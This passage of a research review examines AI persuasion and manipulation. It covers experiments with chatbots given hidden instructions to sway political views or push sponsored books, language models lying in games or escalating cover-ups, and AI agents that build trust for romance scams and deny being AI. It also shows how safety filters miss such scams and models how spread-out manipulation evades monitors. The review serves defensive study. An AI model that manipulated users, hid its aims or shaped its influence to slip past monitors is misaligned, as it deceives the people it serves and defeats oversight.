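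On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. That lead shrank by about 1 point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Human persuaders did not become less effective. In a follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3, the decline was similar, at 0.8 points per question.

The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People's compliance fell by 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for the wrong answer, and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points when it argued for the right one. After people had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. With human persuaders, it barely changed.

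The researchers conclude that people learned to discount Claude after seeing it argue for something they knew was wrong. They did not plan this analysis in advance. They also found that both models used more repetitive phrasing than people did, which may have made their persuasion easier to recognise. Either way, an agent that keeps arguing for false claims to the same person risks losing its influence. Small hints that never contradict what the person knows might avoid this.

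### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, which was too blatant to go unnoticed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a subtler version of the same idea in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built their own chatbot platform, with features such as web search and voice chat, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

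For the first four weeks, participants used the platform for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. This gave them time to get used to it, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- **Stealth:** 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
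- **Control:** 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- **Overt:** 632 people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations that touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could then mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this only if an opening arose, and at most once per conversation.

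The chatbot followed a standing instruction, worded the same for everyone assigned to the same side, and did not plan a campaign for each user. It was not told to track a user's opinion, build an argument across several conversations or create its own openings. Most participants also used only the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, which had its reasoning mode switched off. Just 28% ever tried the alternative, Claude Sonnet 5, which reasoned before replying. The experiment therefore tests the effect of many small pushes without much planning behind them.

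After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to the platform for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention. People had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income if the chatbot was arguing for it, and 1.8 if the chatbot was arguing against it.

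The stealth group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, compared with 0.36 for the single overt conversation. The stealth effect passed the preregistered one-sided significance test, but its 95% interval runs from zero to 0.069. On a question about supporting a payment of $1,500 a month, the stealth and overt effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues note that a small effect could matter in a close election, though the interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

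The estimated effect showed no clear growth across seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks. It stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations and was never statistically significant. But most of the stealth group had seen no mention until the last few weeks, so these surveys were a poor test of whether the effects of repeated pushes accumulate.

### Why the effect was so small

In a separate test before the launch, a single persuasive conversation shifted opinions on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

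Concealment alone does not explain the small effect either. During the four weeks before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media benefits mental health, and for the others it had to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, five times the later stealth effect, even though the chatbot concealed its aim in both cases. Here it could make its case in full because social media was already the topic of conversation. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, which was not distinguishable from zero, after about nine.

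In ordinary use, such openings were less common. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. These still offered better opportunities than most political subjects, such as immigration (0.3%) and abortion (0.04%).

Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people the message had reached, to see whether the lack of exposure could explain the result. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067, or 0.068 with unrounded figures. The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through those conversations.

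| Type of persuasion | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth, whole group | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Stealth, people reached | 0.068 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Hidden argument about social media | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

Low exposure therefore accounts for about a factor of two. Even among people it reached, stealth persuasion had only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

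One likely reason is that the mentions were short. In a typical stealth conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. The chatbot also weakened its case when it was supposed to oppose basic income, often describing the policy's benefits before expressing doubts.

Timing probably contributed too. The researchers measured the effect of the overt conversation immediately afterwards, but someone in the stealth group might have seen the last mention weeks before the survey. Among people with a suitable opening in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. This comparison is less reliable because recent openings were not randomly assigned.

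Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so they don't know how long the overt effect lasted. If it had faded to about 40% of its original size within a month, as the effect of the GPT-4o conversations did in the British experiments, it would have been about 0.14, still four times the stealth effect at the end of the eight weeks.

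The researchers also tested whether more exposure produced more persuasion. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would find. Within the stealth group, the third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the opinions of those with the most did not shift more. This is weak evidence against accumulation, because the difference was only about one conversation per person. If every persuasive conversation had added equally to the overall effect, the expected difference in opinion shift would have been about 0.03 standard deviations, too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

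The stealth chatbot's influence was also limited because it rarely brought up basic income. A classifier identified about 18 conversations per participant that might have led to the topic, but the chatbot raised it in only 11% of them. The researchers had also added a filter that deleted a reply's closing paragraph if another model classified its mention of basic income as forced.

An agent that planned ahead might have used more of these openings, steered conversations towards the subject or remembered which arguments a user had already rejected. A company could also train a model to persuade instead of relying on an instruction. The experiment tested none of this, so a planned campaign might still work even though occasional, brief remarks had little effect.

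### What users noticed

The chatbot's remarks were mild, but they affected how people saw it. The stealth group rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them, and 0.12 higher for seeming biased. People in the stealth group were also less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each. These differences only just reached statistical significance. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages, and their trust in the platform did not differ detectably.

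Compared with a neutral chat, the overt conversation raised ratings of how much the chatbot was trying to persuade by 1.55 standard deviations, making it about twelve times as noticeable as the stealth chatbot. It was also about ten times as effective.

These ratings measure suspicion rather than detection, because the researchers did not ask people what the chatbot was trying to persuade them of. Some may have sensed a bias without connecting it to basic income. The researchers had also told everyone at the start that they might encounter persuasive information. Users of an ordinary chatbot get no such warning and might be less suspicious.

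Velez and colleagues argue that a company could increase its influence by raising political subjects more often or arguing more forcefully, but that either would make the effort easier to detect. They did not test this on users, but they checked how appealing more forceful replies might be. They used the overt instruction to generate new replies to 437 opening messages from conversations in which the stealth chatbot had brought up basic income. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the stealth replies higher in 67% of the pairs. When the overt reply also mentioned basic income, that figure rose to 80%.

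## Winning trust first and making the request later

The stealth chatbot in the eight-week experiment argued its case a little at a time, so every mention of basic income was a clue to its aim. An agent could instead be honest and useful for weeks, then deceive its target once, when the most is at stake.

### Why a dishonest adviser tells the truth

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analysed this strategy mathematically. In his model, a client relies on an adviser whose motives are uncertain and can judge the adviser only by past conduct. A dishonest adviser who lies about something minor gains little and loses the client's trust. The adviser can therefore do better by telling the truth while the stakes are low and deceiving the client when they are high, which Sobel describes as cashing in on a reputation.

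Suppose Maria can choose among 100 advisers, 50 honest and 50 dishonest, and in the first month she asks them only about small matters. If 25 of the dishonest ones reveal their dishonesty, 75 advisers still have a clean record, and 50 of those are honest. A clean record then raises the chance that an adviser is honest from 1/2 to 2/3. But if all 50 dishonest advisers wait until later to deceive her, all 100 have a clean record and the chance stays at 1/2.

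In general, if a share *p* of advisers is honest and a share *q* of the dishonest ones give themselves away, the chance that an adviser with a clean record is honest is

p ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Good conduct is evidence of honesty only if some dishonest advisers fail to imitate it, so a client who overestimates *q* can trust an adviser far too much. Suppose Maria assumes that half of the remaining dishonest advisers slip up each month. After four months without a lie, she would be 94% sure that an adviser was honest. If the dishonest ones are all waiting for a bigger prize, the true probability is still 50%.

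A client who understands this can make waiting pointless for dishonest advisers unless enough of them give themselves away early. Suppose Maria moves her savings only if her adviser is at least 60% likely to be honest, and she knows how many dishonest advisers wait. If all of them wait, only half the advisers she might have are honest, so she ignores everyone's advice. She follows the advice only if at least 17 of the 50 dishonest advisers have given themselves away, which leaves 50 honest advisers among 83 or fewer.

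That protection may be weaker with AI systems, since copies of the same system tend to behave alike. If a firm instructs every copy of Maria's assistant to wait, none will reveal the plan early, and Maria can't infer the firm's intentions from a good month. But a single exposed case would be evidence against every copy.

An agent needs to estimate how useful the target's trust will be later in order to choose this strategy for itself. Cicero, the Diplomacy agent, had no such estimate. But a person can plan the sequence in advance and give it to the agent as a script.

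### Small requests before large ones

Psychologists have tested planned sequences of requests on people since the 1960s. The best known is the foot-in-the-door technique, a small request followed by a larger one. In the original experiment, published in 1966, Freedman and Fraser asked women to let a team of men into their homes to list the household's products. Among women who had answered a few questions by phone some days earlier, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who received only this larger request.

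Later studies usually found smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. The correlation for the 1966 result is about 0.32. If the two groups are the same size and half of all people agree to the large request, a correlation of 0.17 means that 58.5% agree after receiving the small request and 41.5% agree without it.

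The technique also worked only for causes that benefit other people, so the result is a poor guide to how people would respond to a salesperson or a swindler. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports direct replications of the original experiment in two countries. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either.

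The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order, starting with a request so large that most people refuse and then making a smaller one. The 1984 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.15, and the technique worked only if the smaller request followed quickly. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers report that they repeated the original experiment with 410 people in Cologne about 45 years later and found almost the same pattern. In another meta-analysis, Burger and Caputo (2015) found that making the terms worse after someone has agreed, a tactic associated with car sales, also reliably increases compliance.

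These experiments show that the order of requests matters, but they provide little evidence about trust. In the foot-in-the-door technique, the target does the requester a favour, whereas Maria's assistant does favours for her. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, found that the technique could work even when the second request came from a different person, who had had no chance to earn the target's trust. It backfired when the same person asked again immediately.

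Burger (1999) reviews the research in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* and names several processes that may affect compliance. People who have helped once may come to see themselves as helpful, or may want to act consistently. They may also resist because they feel pushed, which could help explain why the results vary so much. The requester needs little foresight, only two prepared requests and perhaps a pause between them.

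### Do language models build trust before they lie?

If language models adopted Sobel's strategy on their own, they would lie rarely at first and more often later. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how often models broke their word over ten rounds of play. Groups of five agents played six games. In one, the diner's dilemma, each agent orders a cheap or an expensive meal and the group splits the bill.

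In each round, agents wrote a private plan, announced a choice to the group and then made their actual choice, which could differ from the announcement. They then saw everyone's actual choices and rated how much they trusted one another. The table shows how often agents chose differently from what they had announced in groups where all the agents used the same model.

| Model and game | First round | Later rounds |
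|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, diner's dilemma | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, diner's dilemma | 100% | 6% in the second round, then 12–28% |
| GPT-5.2, public goods | 97–100% | 1% by the ninth |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tragedy of the commons | 95% | 41% by the tenth |
| GPT-5.2, volunteer's dilemma | 10% | 33–38% by the fifth |

Broken announcements became more common in only one of the 18 combinations of model and game: GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where one agent must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Even there, only 4.5% of the broken announcements were foreseen in the private plans, so GPT-5.2 seems mostly to have changed its choice after hearing the others.

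By contrast, in the games where models broke their word most often, more than 90% of the broken announcements were lies the models had already planned in private. But each plan concerned the coming round, which is a much shorter horizon than building a reputation to exploit later.

A broken announcement was not always exploitative either. Llama-4-Maverick kept announcing that it would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which saved everyone money. The games also gave models little reason to build credibility for later use, because every round was worth the same and there was no high-stakes round to wait for. Models might behave differently if waiting could bring a larger gain.

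*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer simulation with more varied work. A model acting as a consultant completed 14 linked tasks for a start-up, from estimating the market to preparing the launch. It reported to a simulated supervisor, which kept running scores for its trust in the consultant, satisfaction with the work and comfort with the relationship. Random events put the consultant under pressure. For example, a mild version of one event removed part of the survey data, and the most severe version removed all the main research results. An independent auditor agent then reviewed the full record for deception.

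The amount of deception varied across 11 models and rose with pressure. The supervisor's trust fell as the deception continued. Some models that seemed honest in short tests deceived substantially in this test. Xu and colleagues also found "chains of deception", in which one misrepresentation led to others that escalated. These chains became visible only in the record as a whole.

This looks more like a cover-up than a confidence trick. The consultant hides a problem when it arises and then has to tell more lies to protect the first, so it loses trust along the way instead of building trust to exploit at the end. The lies can multiply without any long-range plan, because each one may be a reaction to the latest difficulty. Xu and colleagues also chose events that would tempt the models to deceive, so the results do not show how often models would do so in ordinary work.

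### How romance-baiting scams divide the work

Neither experiment shows models adopting Sobel's strategy unprompted. In organised fraud they wouldn't have to, because people have already written the plan. In romance-baiting scams, scammers build a friendship or romance with the victim by text message over weeks or months, then press the victim to put money into a fake investment platform.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues investigated how criminal organisations run these scams and how much of the work AI could take over. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims. The insiders were 115 low-level scammers, most of whom had survived human trafficking, and 30 people in more senior or specialised roles, such as compound managers and money launderers.

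The researchers divide the scam into three stages: "hook", "line" and "sinker". Workers first make contact and drop people who have little money or seem too sceptical. They then build trust through daily conversation and emotional support. Once the victim trusts them, they hand the conversation to senior specialists, who carry out the theft. The researchers examined one division of about 300 people in Myanmar in detail and found that 87% of its staff worked on the first two stages.

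Much of the planning therefore happens before the conversation begins, and the person writing the messages may not know the whole plan. One worker told the researchers about keeping victims interested and then transferring the account to another team, without knowing how that team took the money. An AI doing the same job would not need to plan the theft or have any information about it.

Scammers already use AI for parts of this work. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. None described an AI that handled the entire trust-building stage alone. The insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper.

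### A week with two partners

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could build this kind of trust by itself. They invited volunteers to a study of how relationships form online and told them they would be chatting with two people. One partner was actually an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation. The human partners came from the first author's university and received six hours of training. Participants texted both partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The conversations stayed platonic, and the researchers told participants the truth at the end.

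On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. In the sample of 22, about ten people (46%) complied with the AI's request and about four (18%) with the human partners' request. Participants also gave the AI higher scores for overall trust, emotional trust and connection, and typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The AI's lead on reliability was not statistically significant.

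The sample is too small to estimate the size of the gap with much precision. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant but report no test of it. About ten people complied with the AI and four with the human partner. With those numbers, a standard test for paired answers would find a significant difference only if everyone who complied with the human partner also complied with the AI. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out, some because they lost interest, so those who remained may have been unusually receptive.

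The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext, and some participants may have found one app more useful. Installing an app is also a much smaller commitment than investing savings. On the other hand, the human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers get, and the participants were probably more familiar with technology than typical victims.

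The experiment did not isolate the effect of planning. Both partners followed a seven-day agenda that the researchers based on scammers' playbooks. Each morning, the software gave the AI its instructions for the day and summaries of the earlier conversations, so the model did not have to devise a week-long strategy. Its advantage may have come from responding more attentively to participants or from talking with them much more.

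The study also doesn't show that a week of trust-building made people more likely to comply, because it had no comparison group that received the same request on the first day. The experiment tests who can follow a trust-building script more successfully.

Some participants briefly wondered whether their partner was an AI, but nearly all decided that it was human. After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result also suggests that the conversations contained usable clues that people had explained away or not known how to interpret. The study did not measure whether anyone noticed that the AI's friendliness served a later request, which is different from recognising that it was an AI.

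Asking the agent directly whether it was an AI would not have helped. The researchers gave the agent's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then asked each model five versions of the question 20 times. None ever admitted to being an AI. Newer models have since replaced all three and may respond differently.

### What a filter could find

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether three widely available safety filters could detect the trust-building stage. For ethical reasons, they used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 romance-baiting dialogues instead of sending real ones to outside companies. Each covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day. They generated the same number of dialogues about fake tax demands, online shopping scams and ordinary matters. The filters checked each message separately, and the researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if at least one message triggered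 the filter.

| Dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary conversations | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The filters flagged some romance-baiting dialogues, but when the researchers read the flagged messages, every one was harmless, so they put the detection rate at 0%. One filter, for example, labeled a fond joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Each dialogue has 210 to 350 turns, which gives even a filter with a low error rate many chances to raise a false alarm.

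Llama Guard can recognise fraud from threats and demands for money, as its results on the tax scams show. The romance-baiting dialogues contained no such demand because they ended before anyone tried to take the victim's money. OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly look for toxic or harmful language, and they missed all the other scams too. The test shows that these filters cannot recognise the preparation for a scam, but it did not measure how they would perform on a complete one.

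Even so, the dialogues contained some manipulation. The researchers had told GPT-4.1 to include tactics from a scammers' playbook, such as calculated flattery and invented hardships, and experts on these scams reviewed a sample of the dialogues to check that they were realistic. A reader who knew the playbook might have become suspicious. Manipulation by Maria's assistant would be harder to spot, because its month of honest tax help could contain nothing manipulative.

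Unlike repeated remarks about gold, a month of honest help may even make a monitor that remembers past conversations less likely to flag manipulation. The monitor would then be making the same mistake Maria made with the advisers, because a patient manipulator would also have given a month of honest help.

Gressel and colleagues suggest looking for warning signs across a whole dialogue, such as rapidly growing intimacy followed by talk of money. But even a monitor that reads everything the AI writes could miss these scams if the AI only builds trust, then hands over to a person who makes the request from another account. The company that provides the AI would see a friendly conversation that ends without a request.

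## What one message reveals when influence is spread out

The filters in the romance-baiting study checked each message separately and missed the trust-building stage. Better filters might catch more, but one mildly manipulative message is only weak evidence of manipulation, because harmless messages sometimes look suspicious too. A simple statistical model shows how much this limits a monitor that checks one message at a time, and how much it gains by combining messages.

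### A suspicion score for each message

Suppose a monitor gives every message a suspicion score. Harmless messages get different scores by chance, since a joke can resemble flattery and a sensible warning can resemble scaremongering. Assume these scores follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of manipulative messages follow the same curve shifted up by *d*. A larger *d* means the manipulation is easier to spot.

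The monitor flags every score above a threshold. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33. The monitor's recall is then

P(Z > 2.33 − d)

where Z is the score of a randomly chosen harmless message.

If Maria's assistant recommends gold in a single hard sell with a shift of 3, the monitor catches it 75% of the time. If the assistant instead makes nine mild remarks with a shift of 1/3 each, the monitor catches each one only about 2% of the time, barely more often than it flags a harmless message.

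A conversation-level monitor can add up the nine scores. The shifts add up to 3. The random variation grows more slowly, because high and low scores partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the sum is √9 = 3. The combined shift is therefore 3 ÷ 3 = 1 standard deviation, and the monitor catches the conversation about 9% of the time. For *n* messages with the same shift, the combined shift is

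n × d ÷ √n = d × √n

This comparison assumes that nine mild remarks influence Maria as much as one hard sell. They may not, because she could forget the first remark before she hears the second, or ignore remarks that mild. Suppose each remark needs a shift of 1 for the nine to match the hard sell's influence. The nine shifts then add up to 9, the combined shift is 3, and the monitor again catches 75%.

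| What the assistant sends | Recall from one message | Recall from the sum |
|---|---|---|
| One message with a shift of 3 | 75% | 75% |
| Nine messages with a shift of 1/3 each | 2% | 9% |
| Nine messages with a shift of 1 each | 9% | 75% |

Adding up the scores helps with both sets of nine remarks, but it helps much more if small pushes are inefficient. The eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion is weak evidence that they are, because people who heard more of the chatbot's remarks did not change their views more.

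### Adding up is not always best

A monitor that combines messages well never does worse than one that looks at a single message, because it can ignore the others. But simply adding the scores can do worse. If the hard sell is one of nine messages and the other eight are harmless, the combined shift is only 1, and the monitor misses the hard sell 91% of the time.

An alternative is to flag a conversation if any message scores above a threshold. Nine messages give nine chances of a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise to about 3.06 to keep the false-positive rate for whole conversations at 1%. The table compares the two rules at that rate.

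| Nine-message conversation | Recall from the highest score | Recall from the sum |
|---|---|---|
| One shift of 3, eight harmless messages | 48% | 9% |
| Nine shifts of 1/3 | 3% | 9% |
| Nine shifts of 1 | 16% | 75% |

Researchers face the same choice in steganalysis, the detection of secret messages hidden in ordinary files. A sender can spread a secret over many images, and an analyst can combine their suspicion scores. According to *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG* (2019), the best way to combine the scores depends on how the sender spread the message. A monitor of conversations rarely knows in advance how an agent will spread its influence. An agent that knew the monitor's rule for combining scores and planned ahead could choose the pattern that the rule detects least well.

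Adding up the messages works even less well in long conversations. If the nine mild remarks are scattered among 100 messages, the combined shift is 3 ÷ √100 = 0.3, and recall falls to 2%. Factories have a similar problem when a machine starts to drift slightly after running well for weeks. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software manual, contrasts charts that judge each measurement or sample by itself with cumulative-sum charts, on which every point reflects all the measurements so far. A common version subtracts a small allowance from each measurement and never lets the running total fall below zero, so a long normal stretch can't cancel out a later drift. A monitor could keep the same kind of running total for a conversation.

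### How much influence can stay hidden

Suppose an agent accepts a 9% risk of being caught by a monitor that uses the sum, which means a combined shift of 1. It can then send nine messages with a total shift of 3, or 900 messages with a total shift of 30, so a hundred times as many messages allow only ten times as much hidden influence.

Engineers who study covert communication call this the square-root law. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) describes it as a limit on how much information a sender can transmit reliably without an observer noticing. The limit grows only with the square root of the number of times the sender uses the channel. The law depends on its assumptions. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) notes that some models of hidden messages allow the amount of information to grow in direct proportion to the number of transmissions.

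By the same arithmetic, a patient manipulator has one advantage: it can exert more influence before the monitor reaches 75% recall. That level of recall requires a combined shift of 3, which takes (3 ÷ d)² messages, where d is the shift per message. With a shift of 1 per message, this takes nine messages, and the agent has exerted 9 units of influence by then. With a shift of 1/3, it takes 81 messages, and the agent has exerted 27 units. Pushing a third as hard therefore triples the agent's influence but takes nine times as many messages. This advantage disappears if the effect of each push fades before the next one comes.

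A monitor can respond by reducing the random variation in its scores. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi and Deppe, 2026), the observer first subtracts whatever it can predict about the signal. The square-root law still holds, but the amount a sender can hide depends on the variation that remains. A monitor of conversations could similarly compare an assistant's reply with what an unmodified assistant would write. If this halved the standard deviation of harmless scores, adding up the nine mild remarks would catch 37% of cases instead of 9%. Velez and colleagues, who ran the eight-week experiment, suggest a related check, in which independent auditors look for chatbots whose answers to the same prompts become more politicised.

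### When the assumptions fail

In the model, the scores of harmless messages are independent, so high and low ones tend to cancel out. But real messages in one conversation share a topic and a style, and an enthusiastic assistant may score a little high in every message without manipulating anyone. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of a sum of nine rises from 3 to about 4.8, and recall for nine messages, each shifted by 1, falls from 75% to 32%. Longer conversations could not raise recall above about 46%, because the shared variation never cancels out. The monitor could recover some of this loss by comparing the assistant with its own usual style.

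The model also assumes that influence leaves a visible signal in proportion to its strength. This assumption can fail completely when the influence comes from building trust. If Maria's assistant gives a month of honest tax help, every message may have a shift of 0. The total shift would then also be 0, however much trust the assistant has earned.

Adding up scores also misses manipulation that depends on how messages combine. The assistant's remark about the limit on state guarantees would get a low score, because it misleads only when taken together with Maria's earlier answer.

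Akbulut and colleagues studied how closely visible signs of manipulation track influence. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, participants either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. The model always had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they let it choose its own tactics but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

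In the conversations about policy, a judge model found at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies in the first version and 8.8% in the second. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people's beliefs or actions. If tactics occurred independently from reply to reply, a perfect detector would find a tactic in 84% of five-reply conversations in the first version and 37% in the second.

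On the other two subjects, by contrast, explicit instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening people's existing preferences about investments and at reversing their preferences about supplements. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics does not consistently predict their success, but they counted tactics only in the policy conversations, one of the three subjects. The gentler version may also have used tactics that were not on the list.

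### Selling books without seeming to

Besides listing tactics, researchers can measure visibility by asking the targets what they noticed. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people chose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, which subtly favoured one of them. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product, and 39% did not notice the steering. It also worked on people who noticed it, though less strongly.

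Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a larger test that varied how hard the assistant tried to hide its intent. They recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US, who each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored. Participants used one of five systems:

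- a search engine that listed sponsored books first
- a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally
- a chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books strongly, without revealing that they were sponsored
- a chatbot that pushed just as strongly but showed "Sponsored" labels, after a warning that it would promote some books
- a chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books subtly, so that users would not suspect anything

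Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| System | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
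| Strong persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Strong persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Instructing the chatbot to be subtle made it less persuasive and harder to detect. Sponsored choices fell by 20.5 percentage points and detection accuracy by 8.4. People who used the subtle chatbot reported bias slightly more often than those who used the neutral one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

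Most people who failed to identify the steering noticed no bias. Those who noticed one usually identified the books the chatbot had favoured correctly, 80% of the time for strong persuasion and 68% for subtle persuasion.

Labels and a warning roughly doubled detection accuracy, but the fall in sponsored choices was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the labels may have had a moderate effect that the experiment could not confirm.

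The results were similar for all five language models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Participants seemed about as happy with books the chatbot had pushed as with other books. When the researchers offered $1 instead of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between systems. After participants learned about the sponsorship, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups.

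### What the subtle chatbot gave up

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues compared the chatbots' descriptions of sponsored books with those of other books. The table shows how much they differed. The first figure, for example, means that the chatbots tailored descriptions to the user's tastes 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books.

| Difference in treatment | Strong persuasion | Subtle persuasion |
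|---|---|---|
| Tailored sponsored books to the user | 65 points | 33 points |
| Added caveats or warnings to other books | 55 points | 38 points |
| Described other books flatly | 42 points | 8 points |
| Extra words for sponsored books | 67 words | 29 words |

Caveats about other books were the strongest predictor that a shopper would choose a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the other books and then by tailoring the pitch to the shopper. Together, the measured tactics and features of wording accounted for more than 90% of the difference in sponsored choices between the strong and subtle versions of the chatbot. These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their tactics in response to each shopper, and some shoppers may have invited more persuasion.

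Neglecting the alternatives is a form of manipulation that a monitor can't detect from one description alone. A flat description of a novel looks harmless until someone compares it with a glowing description of another. In this experiment the chatbot displayed the books together, so a monitor could have compared them within a single message. If an assistant recommended one book at a time, a monitor that checked each message separately couldn't make that comparison.

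### Comparing the loss of effect with the gain in concealment

Even when the chatbot described all books neutrally, 26.8% of shoppers chose a sponsored book, and some of them reported a bias. Subtracting the neutral chatbot's results therefore gives a fairer estimate of what persuasion added. Strong persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points and subtle persuasion by 13.8, so the subtle version kept 40% of the effect. Without this adjustment, subtlety looks better for the seller, because sponsored choices fell by a third while detection accuracy fell by almost half. The same subtraction can be made for detection and for the eight-week experiment, where the control groups provide a baseline.

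| Experiment | Effect that remained | Noticeability that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Book shopping | 40% | 41% (detection accuracy) or 34% (noticed any bias) |
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 9% | 8% ("trying to persuade") or 9% (seemed biased) |

In both experiments, concealment reduced the effect and its noticeability by roughly the same proportion. Based on their own results, Velez and colleagues similarly suggest that a company would struggle to influence people much without being noticed if it only rewrote the chatbot's instructions.

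This calculation is rough because one experiment recorded book choices and the other recorded opinions on a policy. The stealth and overt chatbots in the eight-week experiment also differed in how much they said and when, as well as in concealment. Salvi and colleagues tested strong persuasion in January 2026 and subtle persuasion in a separate experiment in February, although they recruited participants in the same way. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect of subtle persuasion on book choices runs from 5 to 23 points, so the true proportions could differ considerably.

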